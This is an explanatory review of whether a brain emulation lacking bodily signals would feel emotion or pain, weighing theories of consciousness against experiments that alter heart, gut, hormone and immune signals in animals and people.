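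Solms relies on the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things persist by reducing the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense. Seth, who uses the principle himself, says its larger claims are still much debated. The more serious objection is that regulation might work without feeling. Solms grants that a mechanism without consciousness could perhaps have done the same job, but he compares feeling to legs, which we have because they worked, even though animals can move in other ways. That may explain why humans have feelings, but it doesn't show whether a particular emulation feels anything when it regulates its needs.

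### Functionalism and the silicon neuron

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. In the computational version, "consciousness arises when the 'right' kinds of computations occur" (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026, *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*).

In the best-known argument for this view, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person behaves normally throughout. It seems unlikely that a single replacement could end their consciousness, and strange that their consciousness could fade while they kept insisting that nothing had changed. The natural conclusion is that the silicon brain is conscious too.

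Seth gives two replies. The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument assumes its conclusion, because if consciousness depends on living material, the replacements would change it whether or not the person noticed. Others doubt that working replacements are possible. Rosa Cao points out that nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from damaging chemicals, which ties their signals to their metabolism.

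The practical objections are stronger against a silicon implant than against an emulation, because a modeller can add nitric oxide and metabolism to the software, though this takes more computing power. Cao's point is then a reason to make the emulation more detailed, unless the real chemicals matter apart from their effects.

Functionalism alone doesn't settle whether a brain-only emulation feels. The organisation that matters includes inputs and outputs, so a functionalist can hold that a brain without body signals no longer performs the right computations. But functionalism does imply, as Seth agrees, that if a body is needed, a virtual one should be enough.

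### Biological naturalism

Seth argues that a virtual body probably would not be enough for consciousness. Under his biological naturalism, consciousness belongs to "only (but not necessarily all) living systems". His argument begins with predictive interoception. Brains probably evolved to predict because prediction helps to keep a body alive. Staying alive involves even single cells, which continually rebuild their own parts, unlike a car factory, which does not make itself. Seth therefore sees no clear division in a brain between the material and the process.

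In a weaker version of the view, consciousness depends on processes such as electric fields or very fine timing that perhaps only living things can carry out. Seth leans towards a stronger version, in which the material is part of the process, as food is part of digestion. He doesn't claim that consciousness requires carbon, and says his case may be "wrong in the details, or wrong altogether". According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), he also stresses that if computational functionalism is false, conscious software is probably very unlikely, even if biological naturalism is false too.

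Seth compares an emulated brain to a weather simulation, in which nothing gets wet. A commenter in *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth accepts that simulating a computation carries it out, so the two sides disagree about whether feeling is a computation, like addition, or something a simulation only represents, like rain, and neither example settles this.

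Klatzmann and Doerig offer a stronger reply, which separates two versions of the view. In the first, living tissue matters even though a machine could process the same information. A patient with a chip in place of part of the brain would then give the same reports with or without the conscious experience, so no experiment could support the claim. In the second, tissue matters because it processes information in ways no machine can. Researchers can test this version, but it is compatible with functionalism, and they would have to show that the relevant feature of tissue is unique to life and that changing it changes consciousness. Klatzmann and Doerig say no proposal has yet shown both. Kleiner adds in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

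This reply weakens biological naturalism as a scientific hypothesis but doesn't show that it is false. Klatzmann and Doerig accept this for the untestable version. The reply doesn't support functionalism, because the patient's reports also couldn't prove that the chip had preserved consciousness.

### Pain

A theory of emotion may not apply to pain. James limited his theory to emotions with a distinct bodily expression, such as fear, rage and grief, and set aside pleasures and pains that might come from nerve activity itself. Pain also has its own incoming signal, from the nociceptors, and phantom limb pain occurs even when the limb and its nociceptors are gone. An emulation with no heartbeat might therefore feel pain if someone stimulated the right pathways, even if James was right about fear.

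Cases described by the neurologist Henry Head support this separation. Some of his patients had damage to the thalamus on one side, and pinpricks, pressure, heat and cold distressed them more on one side of the body than the other. Cannon points out that the heart and gut can't respond on only one side, so feedback from them can't explain the difference. The unpleasantness of pain must therefore depend partly on the brain's own processing. However, the patients still had working organs, so their cases don't show that pain would feel the same without any organ signals.

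Functionalism and biological naturalism cover pain because they are theories of all conscious experience. Solms's account probably covers the unpleasantness of pain, if avoiding injury counts as a need. Emotion may add to the suffering, for example when an animal dreads the next injury, and feedback from the body could affect that dread without affecting the pain itself.

### Predictions for an emulation

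The table gives each position's prediction about emotional feeling in an otherwise accurate emulation. "Constant signals" means an unchanging heartbeat and resting hormone levels. The first four rows assume that software can feel, which those theories don't address.

| Position | No body signals | Constant signals | Fully simulated body | Covers pain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James | Cool judgements without emotion | A steady bodily feeling that events don't change | Normal emotion | No |
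| Cannon | Emotion largely intact | Emotion largely intact | Little added | Yes, its unpleasantness |
| Damasio and Carvalho | Some feeling, through the as-if loop | Some feeling, though the signals may conflict with the loop | Normal feeling | Partly |
| Predictive interoception | Near normal if the brain ignores the silence, alarm if it trusts it | Normal at rest, with a lasting mismatch under stress | Normal feeling | Not directly |
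| Solms | Fear possible, but bodily needs missing or impossible to satisfy | Fear possible, but no changing bodily needs | Normal feeling, if simulated survival counts | Probably |
| Functionalism | Depends on whether the right computations continue | Depends on whether the right computations continue | Same feeling as the animal | Yes |
| Seth, strong version | None | None | None | Yes |

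## Experiments that change signals from the heart and gut

Theories of emotion disagree about what would happen to feeling without a body. For a long time, experiments could do little to settle this, because nobody could change the signals from one organ without disturbing much else. A drug that speeds up the heart also acts on other tissues, and electrical stimulation of the vagus nerve can slow both the heart and breathing. Newer, more selective methods let experimenters speed up a mouse's heart with light, deceive people about their pulse, or destroy the sensory fibres from a rat's gut, and then see whether anxiety or pain changes.

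### Pacing a mouse's heart with light

If James was right, a racing heart should produce some of the feeling of fear even when nothing frightening has happened. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, tested this in freely moving mice. They injected a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein and a genetic switch that turned the gene on only in heart muscle. Weeks later, each mouse wore a small vest that held an amber light against its hairless chest. Each ten-millisecond flash passed through the skin and triggered a heartbeat. In anaesthetised mice, the heart reliably followed the flashes at up to 900 beats per minute and returned to its own rhythm when the flashes stopped.

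During the behavioural tests, the light paced the heart at 900 beats per minute for half a second and then switched off for a second and a half. Each burst therefore contained only seven or eight beats. If the heart beat at about 660 between bursts, a rate within the normal range for these mice, its average rate would have been:

(0.5 × 900 + 1.5 × 660) ÷ 2 = 720 beats per minute

The bursts resembled the brief irregular rhythms that occur under stress. They also shortened the falls in blood pressure that pacing causes. Control mice wore the same vest and received the same flashes, but their hearts didn't respond to light.

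The team first checked whether the bursts were unpleasant in themselves. They put mice in a two-sided chamber and paced their hearts on only one side. The 16 paced mice spent as much time on that side as the 16 controls and moved just as fast. Paced mice also reacted to the painful heat of a hot plate much as the controls did.

On a raised maze with two walled arms and two exposed ones, the same mice spent less time than the controls on the exposed arms during five minutes of pacing. Nine paced mice also avoided the centre of an open arena more than their five controls did. Pacing at 660 beats per minute had no such effect, so the flashes and the artificial timing of the beats can't explain the results.

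In a third test, eight paced mice and eight controls, all thirsty, pressed a lever up to 50 times for drops of water. Without shocks, the two groups pressed equally readily. The next day, a tenth of the presses delivered a mild foot shock instead of water. The controls carried on as before, but the paced mice slowed down, and three of the eight never finished. The controls pressed less only when the team raised the proportion of shocks to 30 percent.

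### Why the setting matters

These results count against the simplest version of James's theory. If a racing heart were enough for fear, the mice would have avoided the half of the chamber where it happened. The brain seems to treat a fast heartbeat as one piece of evidence of danger, and to give it more weight when there are other signs of risk. Marañón's results from injecting people with adrenaline suggested something similar.

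For a brain-only emulation, this means that an artificial racing heartbeat might cause little distress in a safe virtual setting and much more in a dangerous one. Hsueh's team only added beats, and their method can't slow the heart below its normal rate, so their results don't show whether an emulation without any heartbeat would be less anxious than a mouse in the same danger. In the commentary *Cardiac optogenetics*, Rodriguez-Rozada, Frantz and Tovote (2023) call the imposed racing heart a "rather coarse manipulation" and point out that slowing the heart to reduce anxiety would need more specific methods.

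Hsueh's team also found that pacing activated parts of the brainstem, the prefrontal cortex and the insula. Electrodes in awake mice showed that neurons in the posterior insula fired more during pacing. The team then used a second light, delivered through fibres in the brain, to inhibit the posterior insula while pacing the heart. In the lever test with shocks, all six of these mice finished their 50 presses, compared with one of six whose insula remained active. They still pressed more slowly than on the day without shocks, so inhibiting the insula only partly restored their behaviour. They also spent more time on the exposed arms of the maze.

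Mice with an inhibited medial prefrontal cortex still stopped pressing the lever when their hearts were paced, and they spent no more time on the exposed arms. With six mice in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Inhibiting the posterior insula without pacing the heart didn't make mice bolder, even when 30 percent of lever presses gave shocks. The insula therefore seems to mediate the effect of the racing heart rather than anxiety in general.

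Some caution is warranted because the experimenters knew which mice had light-sensitive hearts, although software scored the mice's movements. Pacing also changes blood pressure, so the brain may have responded to that rather than to heart rate. Hsueh and colleagues think a fall in pressure is an unlikely cause, because drugs that lower blood pressure tend to reduce anxiety or leave it unchanged.

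### A slower heart during fear

When a mouse freezes in fear, its heart slows. Klein, Dolensek and colleagues (2021), in *Fear balance is maintained by bodily feedback to the insular cortex*, taught mice to fear a tone by pairing it with foot shocks. They then played the tone repeatedly without shocks to let the fear fade, a process called extinction. In seven mice with heart and brain sensors, heart rate and insula activity fell together whenever the mice began to freeze.

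The team stimulated the vagus nerve during the tone to disrupt this feedback. Insula activity then rose during freezing instead of falling. Mice that were very fearful to begin with lost their fear of the tone less readily than normal, while less fearful mice lost it more readily. Inhibiting the insula had the same effects, which suggests that body feedback through the insula normally keeps fear from lasting too long or fading too fast.

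If so, an emulation without this feedback might keep its strongest fears and lose its mild ones too easily. That prediction is uncertain because vagus stimulation adds an artificial signal, and the nerve carries information from many organs besides the heart. Vagus stimulation has generally sped up extinction in rats, according to a review by Otsuki, Ichiki and Terunuma (2026), *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors*.

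### False heartbeats and pain

Hsueh's hot-plate test gave no sign that a racing heart affects pain, but it measured only how mice reacted to heat. People can also rate how strong and unpleasant a pain is. Parrotta, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, played heartbeat sounds to 34 people for a minute before giving them an electric shock on the skin. The participants believed they were hearing their own hearts, but the sounds were sometimes faster or slower than their normal heart rate.

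People rated the same shocks as more intense (by 0.57 standard deviations) and more unpleasant (by 0.48) after the faster heartbeat sounds than after the slower ones, a moderate effect. Almost all of the effect came from the faster sounds, since the slower ones produced much the same ratings as sounds that matched the person's normal heart rate.

Their real hearts slowed slightly while they listened to the faster sounds, by 0.36 standard deviations compared with the slower sounds. A person's heart typically slows as they wait for something threatening and speeds up once the pain arrives, so the faster sounds may have made people expect worse pain. If the sounds had simply excited them, their hearts should have sped up.

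In a second experiment, 29 people heard tones that didn't sound like a heartbeat, played at the same range of speeds. Pain ratings didn't clearly differ between faster and slower tones. The difference between the two experiments was statistically significant for pain intensity but not for unpleasantness, which is closer to what matters for suffering. Faster tones did raise intensity ratings a little compared with tones at the person's normal heart rate, so the heartbeat sound may not explain the whole effect.

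Parrotta's team changed what people believed about their hearts without directly manipulating their hearts. The slight slowing resulted from that belief. The study is therefore good evidence that the brain's estimate of what the heart is doing can influence pain, but it doesn't show that signals from the heart can. A brain-only emulation of a person could, in principle, respond to the same deception, because the false information arrives through hearing. Its response would still depend on associations between a pounding heart and danger that the original person learned with a real body.

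### Blood-pressure sensors and pain

Signals from the blood vessels may also reduce pain. Baroreceptors, the stretch-sensitive nerve endings that respond to each heartbeat, help keep blood pressure steady. *Rehabilitation management of the chronic pain-hypertension synergy* describes how they could also limit pain. An injury raises blood pressure, the baroreceptors respond, and the brainstem sends signals down the spinal cord that weaken the incoming pain messages. An emulation without blood vessels would lack this response, so the same nociceptive input might hurt it more.

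The arterial sensors fire most when the heart contracts. *I sync, therefore I am* reports that the brain processes painful stimuli less strongly during the contraction than when the heart relaxes. The review also reports that people rate emotional stimuli as more intense during the contraction, so the signal doesn't simply dull everything.

Venezia, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of artificial baroreflex stimulation on pain perception*, tried to activate baroreceptors directly. They fitted neck cuffs to 29 people without pain and 22 with chronic low back pain. Strong suction from the cuff stretches the carotid arteries, where many baroreceptors lie, and weak suction served as a sham. After six seconds of suction, a probe pressed painfully on the person's thumbnail for two seconds.

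With strong suction, people without chronic pain rated the pressure as less painful, while people with back pain rated it as more painful. The two groups' responses differed significantly, but the analysis didn't find an overall effect of suction across all participants. Strong suction didn't reliably change heart rate, and a technical problem prevented the team from recording blood pressure while it was on, so it is uncertain how strongly the cuffs activated the baroreceptors.

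Long-term pain may change how the brain uses these signals. Venezia's team cites earlier work in which people with higher blood pressure reported less pain if their condition had lasted 6 to 14 months, but more pain if it had lasted over 28 months. Restoring normal pressure signals might therefore increase pain in an emulation copied from an animal with a long-standing injury.

In *Anti-nociceptive properties of cardiopulmonary baroreceptors in patients with chronic back pain* (2025), Iwakuma, Liu and colleagues applied mild suction to patients' lower bodies, which draws blood away from the heart and makes pressure sensors in the heart and lungs fire less. The patients' pain fell, although activating such sensors is usually thought to relieve pain. An earlier report from the same group, *Cardiopulmonary baroreceptors modify pain intensity in patients with chronic back pain* (2023), included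 only 12 patients and 7 healthy volunteers.

The sensors in the heart and those in the arteries may have different effects. In *Vagal blood volume receptors compensate for haemorrhage and posture change*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) identified a small group of vagal neurons in mice that fire with every heartbeat and respond to how much blood fills the heart. These neurons work alongside the arterial baroreceptors but are separate from them. The study didn't measure pain, but it explains why such signals were hard to tell apart in older experiments. The circulation is a closed loop, so a change in blood volume affects sensors in several places at once.

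The animal evidence on pain itself is less direct. Stimulating the nucleus tractus solitarius, the brainstem area that receives signals from the baroreceptors and the vagus nerve, reduces pain in animals, according to *Cardiac-Gated Neuromodulation Increased Baroreflex Sensitivity and Reduced Pain Sensitivity*. Experimenters could do the same in an emulation that included this area. But because the stimulation starts inside the brain, it shows only that activity in this area can reduce pain, not how often a normal heartbeat has that effect.

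The same paper describes a treatment for women with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. The patients received electrical pulses timed to their heartbeat in two sessions of about eight minutes. Afterward, their clinical pain was 35 percent lower, and their baroreflex sensitivity, which is how strongly heart rate responds to changes in blood pressure, was 41 percent higher. Some of the pulses were painful, so the treatment did more than stimulate the baroreceptors.

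### Cutting the gut's sensory fibres

Experiments on the gut have gone further than those on the heart, because surgeons can completely remove some of the gut's signals. In *Gut vagal afferents differentially modulate innate anxiety and learned fear*, Klarer, Arnold and colleagues (2014) cut the vagal sensory fibres that run from the abdomen in rats, using what they describe as the most complete and selective method available. The rats then showed less innate anxiety. They ventured more into exposed parts of a maze and an open arena, and were less wary of unfamiliar food.

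Learned fear changed in the opposite direction. After learning that a tone predicted a shock, the rats kept freezing at the tone for longer than rats with intact fibres once the shocks stopped. Losing the gut's signals therefore didn't make the rats calmer or more fearful in general. *Ascending Vagal Sensory and Central Noradrenergic Pathways Modulate Retrieval of Passive Avoidance* points out that because the surgery came before the training, it is unclear which stage of learning it affected. The rats may have formed a stronger memory of the shock or had more trouble learning that the tone was now safe.

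In a later experiment, killing the vagal neurons that serve the gut with a toxin again reduced innate anxiety in rats. Males were less anxious in three tests, but females only in the test with unfamiliar food. *Neural pathway for gut feelings* (2022) traces part of the effect to the central amygdala, where blocking the inhibitory transmitter GABA restored normal anxiety in male rats. Activating neurons that serve the stomach and duodenum made rats more anxious.

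These signals may matter in everyday life as well as after surgery. Rats that had just eaten after a fast went into the centre of an open arena less than rats that were still fasting, although they covered about the same total distance. *Neural Pathway for Gut Feelings* proposes that gut signals adjust anxiety from meal to meal. An animal has to take risks to find food when it is hungry but can stay hidden when it is full. An emulation without a gut might therefore take risks like a permanently hungry animal, even if its other hunger signals were normal.

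Cutting the vagus nerve in the neck instead makes mice more anxious. Otsuki and colleagues suggest that this is because a cut at the neck also blocks signals from the heart and lungs and severs many of the motor fibres that carry commands to the organs. The studies also differ in species and test methods. Predictions about an emulation's anxiety therefore depend on which organs' signals are missing, and a brain-only emulation would lose them all.

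Electrical stimulation of the whole vagus nerve is even harder to interpret. It reduces anxiety in rats, but *Peripheral effects of vagus nerve stimulation on anxiety and extinction* reports that a drug blocking certain receptors outside the brain prevented this. The same drug did not stop the stimulation from helping rats unlearn fear. The calming effect therefore seems to require a change in the organs, while the effect on learning doesn't. In an emulation, stimulating the brain's vagal inputs might help it unlearn fear without reducing anxiety.

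Illness can make signals from the gut more aversive, just as some conditions make a racing heart more aversive. In mice with an inflamed colon, cutting or poisoning the vagal sensory fibres reduced anxiety in three tests, though not significantly in an open arena, according to *Gastric vagal afferent signaling to the basolateral amygdala mediates anxiety-like behaviors*. In an experiment described in Otsuki's review, using light to activate nerve cells in the colon wall made healthy mice hunch their backs, a sign of pain, but only mice with inflamed colons avoided the experience.

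Signals from the gut can produce reward as well as anxiety. Mice worked to receive light that activated vagal neurons on the right side of the body that carry signals from the upper gut, but activating similar neurons on the left had no such effect. Animals whose vagus nerve was cut below the diaphragm showed less preference for food and water and completed fewer trials for a reward. An emulation without these signals might be less anxious in a new place and also get less pleasure from eating.

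All of these conclusions rest on behaviour. A rat that stays near a wall may be anxious, but it may also be tired, sick or not hungry. Hsueh's team could rule out some such explanations because their paced mice moved normally and pressed the lever normally when there was no risk. Such explanations are harder to rule out after gut surgery, which can change feeding and energy use for weeks.

### Vagal signals in the thalamus

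Organ signals might affect anxiety through the paraventricular thalamus, a thin strip of cells near the middle of the brain, as well as through the insula. In *Paraventricular thalamic neurons respond to vagus nerve activation and modulate anxious behavior*, Xie, Yamakawa and colleagues (2026) stimulated the left vagus nerve of anaesthetised mice. They had cut the nerve on the organ side of the electrode so that the signals could travel only towards the brain. Of 154 neurons recorded in the strip, 33 fired more during stimulation and 22 fired less.

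The team also injected mice with a bacterial toxin after cutting the left vagus nerve, to activate other routes such as the blood. Many cells in the same strip responded, and the team concludes that the two routes mostly use distinct groups of neurons. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because about as many cells responded to both routes as chance would predict. This suggests that a cell with one response is neither more nor less likely to have the other.

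To test how these cells affect behaviour, the team genetically marked the ones that vagus stimulation had activated, then silenced them for a week with a drug in the drinking water. Silencing cells in the front or rear of the strip made mice spend less time on the exposed arms of a maze. Silencing cells in the middle made no difference. Only the mice with silenced rear cells also avoided the centre of an open arena, and they ate less.

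Each silenced group had only five mice, compared with 6 to 11 controls. All the mice were male because the effects of vagus stimulation were not fully reproducible in females. The controls drank plain water, so they don't show what the drug does by itself, but mice with silenced middle cells behaved normally, which makes a general drug effect less likely.

This experiment changed brain cells that respond to the vagus nerve but didn't change the nerve's signals. Those cells may also respond to light, sleep or memory, in which case silencing them would disrupt those responses too. An emulation could contain all these cells and still receive nothing from the vagus nerve. It would be more like a mouse with a cut nerve than like the mice in this experiment, and it wouldn't necessarily be more anxious.

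### How large the effects are

The experiments use different tests, but for some of them it is possible to express the difference between two groups in standard deviations. With a t statistic and group sizes n₁ and n₂, the calculation is:

difference = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

In Hsueh's lever test, for example, introducing shocks affected the paced mice and the controls differently, with a t of about 2.89. With eight mice in each group, the difference is 2.89 × √(1/8 + 1/8), or about 1.4 standard deviations. The last column of the table shows the smallest difference that would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance with groups of that size.

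| Experiment | Outcome | Group sizes | Difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsueh and colleagues, racing heart | Change in lever pressing under risk of shock | 8 and 8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Hsueh and colleagues, insula inhibited during pacing | Change in lever pressing under risk of shock | 6 and 6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Xie, Yamakawa and colleagues, rear thalamic cells silenced | Time on exposed arms | 5 and 11 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
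| Venezia and colleagues, neck suction | Change in pain, people with and without back pain | 22 and 29 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Parrotta and colleagues, heartbeat sounds or other tones | Change in pain intensity | 34 and 29 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The table doesn't show that organ signals matter more for anxiety than for pain, although the effects in mice look two or three times as large as those in people. With eight mice in each group, an experiment would usually miss a true difference of 0.7 standard deviations, and any result that reached significance would exaggerate it. One standard deviation of lever pressing also isn't equivalent to one of pain. All five results are close to the smallest difference their experiment could have detected, so larger repetitions may well find weaker effects.

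### Influence and necessity

All of these experiments disturbed a signal, or the brain's response to it, in an animal or person who had always had a body. They can show that the signal influences anxiety or pain, but not that anxiety or pain depends on it. For example, a racing heart can make a mouse more cautious even if a mouse whose brain received no signals from its heart could still be afraid.

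Removing a signal is a better test of whether it is necessary. Klarer's rats still learned to fear the tone without vagal signals from the gut, so those signals can't be essential for fearful behaviour. But the rats kept their heartbeat, hormones and the spinal nerves from their organs, any of which might have been enough to sustain the feeling of fear.

These results can't be added up to predict what happens when every signal is missing. Cutting the gut's sensory fibres reduces innate anxiety, but cutting the whole vagus nerve at the neck increases it. An emulation copied from an adult mouse would lose all its organ signals at once, and none of these experiments reproduces that.

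## Experiments that change hormones, immune signals and hunger

After Klarer's team cut the vagal fibres from the gut, their rats could still receive signals from the gut and other organs through the blood. The adrenal glands, the immune system and fat tissue release substances that reach the brain this way, over minutes to days. Experimenters can remove the source of a substance, replace the substance at a set dose, and see how behaviour changes. The results for corticosterone, immune signals and hunger differ, so losing some of these signals would probably reduce distress, and losing others might increase it.

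### How corticosterone restrains its own release

The brain has two receptors for corticosterone, the mineralocorticoid receptor (MR) and the glucocorticoid receptor (GR). MR binds the hormone more tightly, so at low levels the hormone acts mostly through MR. It activates GR strongly only when levels rise, under stress or at the daily peak. Brinks, van der Mark and colleagues (2007) report in *Differential MR/GR Activation in Mice Results in Emotional States* that MR occurs mainly in the hippocampus and GR throughout the brain.

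A rise in corticosterone limits itself in two ways. *Paraventricular Hypothalamic Mechanisms of Chronic Stress Adaptation* describes a fast one, in which the hormone acts at or near the surface of CRH neurons in the hypothalamus. These neurons then produce endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like molecules, which travel backwards across the synapse and reduce how much of the excitatory transmitter glutamate the neurons receive. In the slower way, GR changes gene activity in the cell nucleus. This takes too long to end a brief stress response, but it affects how much CRH the neurons make over hours and days.

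A brain-only emulation would lack both restraints because no hormone would return to the brain. In the short term, its CRH neurons might stay too active between stressful events, as they did in Kim's mice without corticosterone.

Over longer periods, removing the adrenal glands raises CRH production in the hypothalamus, and replacing corticosterone lowers it again. Reviews disagree about how animals without adrenal glands respond to stress. *The Hypothalamic-Pituitary-Adrenal Axis* reports that output from the hypothalamic cells is higher than normal both at rest and under stress. *Gene Regulation System of Vasopressin and Corticotoropin-Releasing Hormone* cites evidence that CRH gene activity after stress was lower in such rats, which suggests that a normal response needs some corticosterone. The same review reports that in the amygdala, corticosterone instead increases CRH production or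 leaves it unchanged. An emulation without corticosterone might therefore have too much CRH in the hypothalamus and too little in the amygdala.

### Anxiety in mice without adrenal glands

Brinks and colleagues removed the adrenal glands from three groups of male mice. One group received no replacement hormone, and the other two received pellets under the skin that released a low or high dose of corticosterone. A fourth group had sham surgery that left their glands in place. Each group had seven mice.

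After a mouse's adrenal glands are removed, scattered cells nearby still produce a little corticosterone. The level stays near the normal daily minimum and no longer rises with stress or at certain times of day.

Three days after surgery, the team began putting the mice in a box with a board in the middle. The board held ten small cylinders, three of which contained a piece of almond that the mouse could reach. The team interpreted avoiding the board as a sign of anxiety.

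| Group | Corticosterone before testing (ng/ml) | Corticosterone after testing (ng/ml) | Time on the central board in the first days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrenal glands intact | 14 | 18 | Short |
| Glands removed, no pellet | 12 | 15 | Long |
| Glands removed, low-dose pellet | 89 | 33 | Long |
| Glands removed, high-dose pellet | 168 | 89 | Short |

The high dose raised corticosterone to about the level Kim's mice had half an hour after the white noise began, but kept it high for days. Mice given the high dose also left about twice as many droppings as the others, another sign of arousal. From the fourth day on, few differences in time on the board were significant.

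The mice with intact glands were unexpectedly anxious. Their resting corticosterone level was almost the same as in the calm mice without glands, so it can't explain the difference. But they could still produce a surge of corticosterone when they entered the strange box. Mice with the low-dose pellet had a fairly high level but no surge, and they were calm. A surge may matter more for anxiety than a moderately raised level, although Brinks and colleagues did not measure corticosterone during the test.

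The operation itself doesn't seem to have made the intact mice anxious. In a follow-up with six mice per group, mice that had never had surgery behaved the same way, and mice that had already found almonds in similar cylinders at home were less anxious.

Removing the adrenal glands also removes the main source of adrenaline in the blood, which might explain some of the calm. The mice without glands may simply have wanted the almonds more. But higher CRH production in the hypothalamus probably didn't make any of the mice anxious, because the groups where the team expected it were the calm ones.

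Adrenal removal had a similar effect in mice made anxious by early weaning. Mice weaned too early have high corticosterone as adults. In *Early weaning increases anxiety via brain-derived neurotrophic factor signaling*, they entered the exposed arms of a maze less often than normally weaned mice did. Early-weaned mice without adrenal glands entered them about as often as normally weaned mice with intact glands. The experiment didn't include normally weaned mice without adrenal glands, so it shows that removing excess hormone helps, but not what happens when an ordinary mouse loses its normal supply.

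Fear seems to follow the same pattern. Brinks and colleagues cite rat experiments in which a drug that prevented the rise in corticosterone also reduced freezing. In other experiments, rats given corticosterone were more anxious in a maze a day later, unless the experimenters had blocked GR in the lateral septum, a region deep in the front of the brain.

Losing surges of corticosterone would therefore probably make an emulation less anxious. The evidence is moderate, since several methods agree but the groups are small. None of these mouse experiments also tested losing the resting supply, because the mice without adrenal glands still had enough hormone to occupy many of their mineralocorticoid receptors (MR).

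### Minutes, days and weeks of exposure

Corticosterone inhibits CRH neurons within minutes, but it can have the opposite effect when it stays high for weeks. In *Angelica gigas ameliorate depression-like symptoms in rats following chronic corticosterone injection*, 21 days of corticosterone injections increased the number of CRH-containing fibres in the paraventricular nucleus by 164 percent. The rats also spent less time in the centre of an open arena than rats injected with salt solution.

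Longer exposure doesn't always raise CRH, however. In *Dysregulated Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal Axis Function Contributes to Altered Endocrine and Neurobehavioral Responses*, animals drank a low dose for four weeks. Their hypothalamic neurons contained less of the messenger RNA that cells use to make CRH, and the amount in the amygdala did not change. Each group had only four animals.

The two experiments used different doses, delivered the hormone differently and measured different things. An injection causes a daily peak, while drinking spreads the dose out. Antibody staining shows how much CRH a cell contains, which can rise because the cell makes more or because it releases less.

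Brinks's low-dose mice were calm after several days of moderately raised corticosterone, but the rats in the 21-day experiment were anxious. The duration, the dose or the daily peaks could explain the difference. No experiment described here varied the duration alone, so a modeller could not use these experiments to work out how a week of constant corticosterone would affect an emulation.

### Corticosterone and pain

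Stress around the time of an operation can prolong the pain, and corticosterone seems to be responsible. In *Short-term pre- and post-operative stress prolongs incision-induced pain hypersensitivity*, experimenters cut the skin of one hind paw in rats and immobilised some of the rats for short periods. Nine days later, the immobilised rats were still unusually sensitive to touch, heat and cold in the injured paw. Removing the adrenal glands, while supplying a resting level of the hormone in the drinking water, eliminated this extra sensitivity. It did not affect the uninjured paw, or the injured paw of rats that had not been immobilised.

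This fits the anxiety results, because the rats did better when they kept a resting supply of corticosterone but had no surge. It also suggests that corticosterone doesn't set an animal's basic sensitivity to pain, since its effect appeared only when injury and stress occurred together.

Too little corticosterone can also worsen pain. *Corticotropin-releasing hormone deficiency results in impaired analgesic response during CFA-induced inflammation* examined mice that cannot make this hormone and so produce too little corticosterone. When an injected irritant inflamed a paw, these mice had a lower pain threshold than normal mice. Four days of corticosterone in their drinking water before the injection raised their threshold to normal. Corticosterone also reduced inflammatory signals in the paw and increased the activity of a gene for a precursor of the body's own opioids.

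Some of this pain relief probably came from corticosterone suppressing inflammation in the paw. An emulation without a body would have no inflamed paw, so losing the hormone would not increase its pain in this way.

Corticosterone also acts in the spinal cord. According to *Glucocorticoid regulation of ATP release from spinal astrocytes underlies diurnal exacerbation*, mice with a partly tied sciatic nerve become more sensitive to touch at a certain time of day. The experimenters traced this to adrenal hormones, which regulate the release of the signalling molecule ATP from support cells in the cord. A week after the injury, the mice had the same daily corticosterone rhythm as healthy mice, so the hormone affected their pain but was not a marker of it. A brain-only emulation would lose the daily change in sensitivity even if someone added corticosterone to the simulated brain, because the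 cells that respond to it lie outside the model.

Losing corticosterone would therefore distort pain, increasing or decreasing it depending on the type of injury and whether stress accompanied it. There is fairly good evidence that the hormone affects pain in whole animals, but the evidence about a brain on its own is weak because these experiments changed the hormone's effects on the brain, spinal cord and injured tissue at once.

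### How an infection makes an animal feel ill

An infected mouse stops eating, moves less, looks for warmth, avoids other mice, becomes more sensitive to pain and often has a fever. These changes are called sickness behaviour. They are mostly the brain's response to the infection, and experimenters can produce them without live bacteria by injecting lipopolysaccharide (LPS), a component of bacterial cell walls.

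Immune cells that detect LPS release interleukin-1β and other cytokines, small proteins that carry signals between cells. The signal can then reach the brain through the blood or the vagus nerve.

Most cytokines do not pass easily from the blood into the brain, but the barrier is leaky in a few places. Cells there and in the walls of blood vessels respond to cytokines by producing prostaglandin E2, which acts on nearby neurons. Fever depends on this step. *Role of the Preoptic Area in Sleep and Thermoregulation* reports that mice lacking an enzyme for making prostaglandin E2 get no fever from LPS, and that injecting prostaglandin E2 into the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, causes fever in rats.

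In the other route, cytokines in the abdomen excite sensory fibres of the vagus nerve, which carry the signal to the brainstem.

### Cutting the nerve before the illness

Watkins and colleagues cut the vagus nerve below the diaphragm and then injected interleukin-1β into the abdomen, and the animals' temperature did not rise. *Neural reflex regulation of systemic inflammation* describes this result and related ones. Cutting the nerve also prevented LPS or interleukin-1β from reducing the animals' motivation to get food, and it suppressed the heightened pain that follows an injection of LPS into the abdomen. However, cutting the nerve had little effect on fever when the LPS went directly into the blood.

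The vagus therefore seems to matter most when the infection starts in the abdomen, but even then it is not the only route. *Peripheral and central compensatory mechanisms for impaired vagus nerve function* reports that corticosterone still rose after LPS in rats with a cut vagus. These rats also had more prostaglandin E2 in their blood than rats with an intact nerve, and the extra prostaglandin may have compensated for the lost nerve signals.

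The rats with a cut vagus nerve also had a smaller rise in the cytokine interleukin-6. Cutting the vagus also blocks signals from the brain to the organs, which can change the immune response. Some of the benefit in the classic experiments may therefore have come from weaker inflammation rather than from blocking the signal to the brain, which makes the experiments less conclusive about pain than they first appear.

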